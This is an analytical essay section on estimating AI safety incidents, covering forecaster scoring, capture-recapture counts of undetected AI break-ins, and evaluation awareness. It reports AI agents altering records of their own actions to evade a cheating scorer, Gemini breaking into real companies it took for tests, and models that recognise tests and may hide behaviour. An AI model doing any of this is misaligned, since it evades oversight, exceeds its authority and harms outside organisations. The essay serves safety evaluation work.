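Suppose one forecaster at the start of 2026 gave a 30% chance that an AI agent would break into an outside organisation during a test that year, and another gave 1%. Once it happened, the evidence favoured the first forecaster by a factor of 30 (0.30 ÷ 0.01). Someone who had trusted both equally should now be about 97% confident that the first had the better estimate, and someone who had trusted the second ten times as much should now favour the first by three to one.

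If the year had passed without a break-in, the evidence would have favoured the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.4 (0.99 ÷ 0.70). A rare event can therefore quickly discredit a low estimate, while a year without one barely weakens a moderately high estimate. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi complains about people who ignore this asymmetry by concluding that the risk must be falling because no disaster has happened yet.

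But the factor of 30 doesn't show that the first forecaster is calibrated. She may have given a 30% chance to a hundred other things that never happened. A third forecaster who gave the break-in a 100% chance would beat her by a factor of 3.3, even if he predicts disaster every year. Establishing calibration takes many forecasts, which don't exist for catastrophes.

Several of the four cases share a cause, since Irregular considers the breaches at the four developers it contacted to be a single issue. Once the first had happened, the others were much less surprising. Counting the cases as four separate successes would multiply four factors of 30 and favour the first forecaster by 810,000 to one. If all the cases had come from one mistake, the factor would still be about 30.

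The result also applies only to the event the forecasters judged. A forecaster could be right about break-ins and badly wrong about AI killing thousands of people. No developer's grade in this section included a probability for either event, so nobody can score the developers the same way.

### Estimating what nobody found

Every known incident is one that somebody detected, so a list of known incidents makes detection look better than it is. If a company has found ten break-ins, the list doesn't show whether it caught all of them or missed another 90. Hospitals have the same problem with their error reports.

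The average time taken to discover the known break-ins will tend to understate the true average, especially for recent incidents, because it leaves out those not yet found. For example, a break-in from May that took six months to find would still have been unknown at the end of July. The average may rise as people discover older incidents.

Two separate searches can help estimate how many incidents are missing. Ecologists use this method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one team searches a developer's records and finds 10 incidents. A second team searches without seeing the first team's results and finds 8, of which 4 are on the first list. The first team found half of the second team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents:

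estimated total = 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20

Together the teams found 14 different incidents, which leaves about 6 that neither found. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If both teams had found 3 of the same incidents instead of 4, the estimated total would be about 27, and with 5 it would be 16.

The calculation also assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that the second team is no more likely to find an incident the first team found than any other. That is doubtful for AI agents, because some break-ins are much easier to notice than others. Suppose there were 50 incidents, 10 obvious and 40 subtle. The first team finds 80% of the obvious ones and the second finds 60%, while each finds only 5% of the subtle ones. The teams would still find about 10 and 8 incidents, but about 5 would be the same, almost all of them obvious. The estimate would be 16, less than a third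 of the true number.

Tips between searchers also make the estimate too low. After the Hugging Face attack, Irregular and the developers knew what to look for and told one another about it, so their lists probably overlap more than independent lists would. If instead one team searches only training runs and the other mostly searches products in public use, they will find few of the same incidents, and the estimate will be too high.

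The method is still worth using, as long as people usually treat the estimate as a minimum when both teams look for the same obvious signs. A developer could ask an outside organisation to search its records without seeing the developer's own list of incidents. Even a poor estimate of 16 incidents would be more informative than a report that lists 10 and doesn't mention that there may be others.

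### When the system affects its own score

Some AI models can recognise a test, so their detectability depends partly on the models themselves. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, argues that readers should therefore treat Anthropic's "very low" risk level with caution. The post argues that Anthropic's reassurance goes further than its evidence in places, but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. It also objects that the AI models used to judge the alignment tests were very similar to the model being tested, so they may share its blind spots.

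In an invented example, a set of tests catches a harmful tendency 90% of the time when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If the model recognises 20% of tests, they catch the tendency 72% of the time. If its successor recognises 80%, the same tests catch it only 18% of the time, and a detectability score that was right for the first model would be badly wrong for the second.

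The Hugging Face attack included a more active version of this problem. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, found that agents had altered records of their own actions so that the automated scorer wouldn't flag them for cheating. Investigators also rely on such records when they search for past incidents.

According to Google, Gemini broke into real companies because it thought they were part of a test, and stopped when it learned they were not. This is in some ways the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. A developer that wants to estimate detectability therefore needs to know both how often a model recognises a test and how often it mistakes the real world for one. Developers can't settle either question by asking the model, because a model that hides its behaviour in tests could also hide that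 it recognises them.
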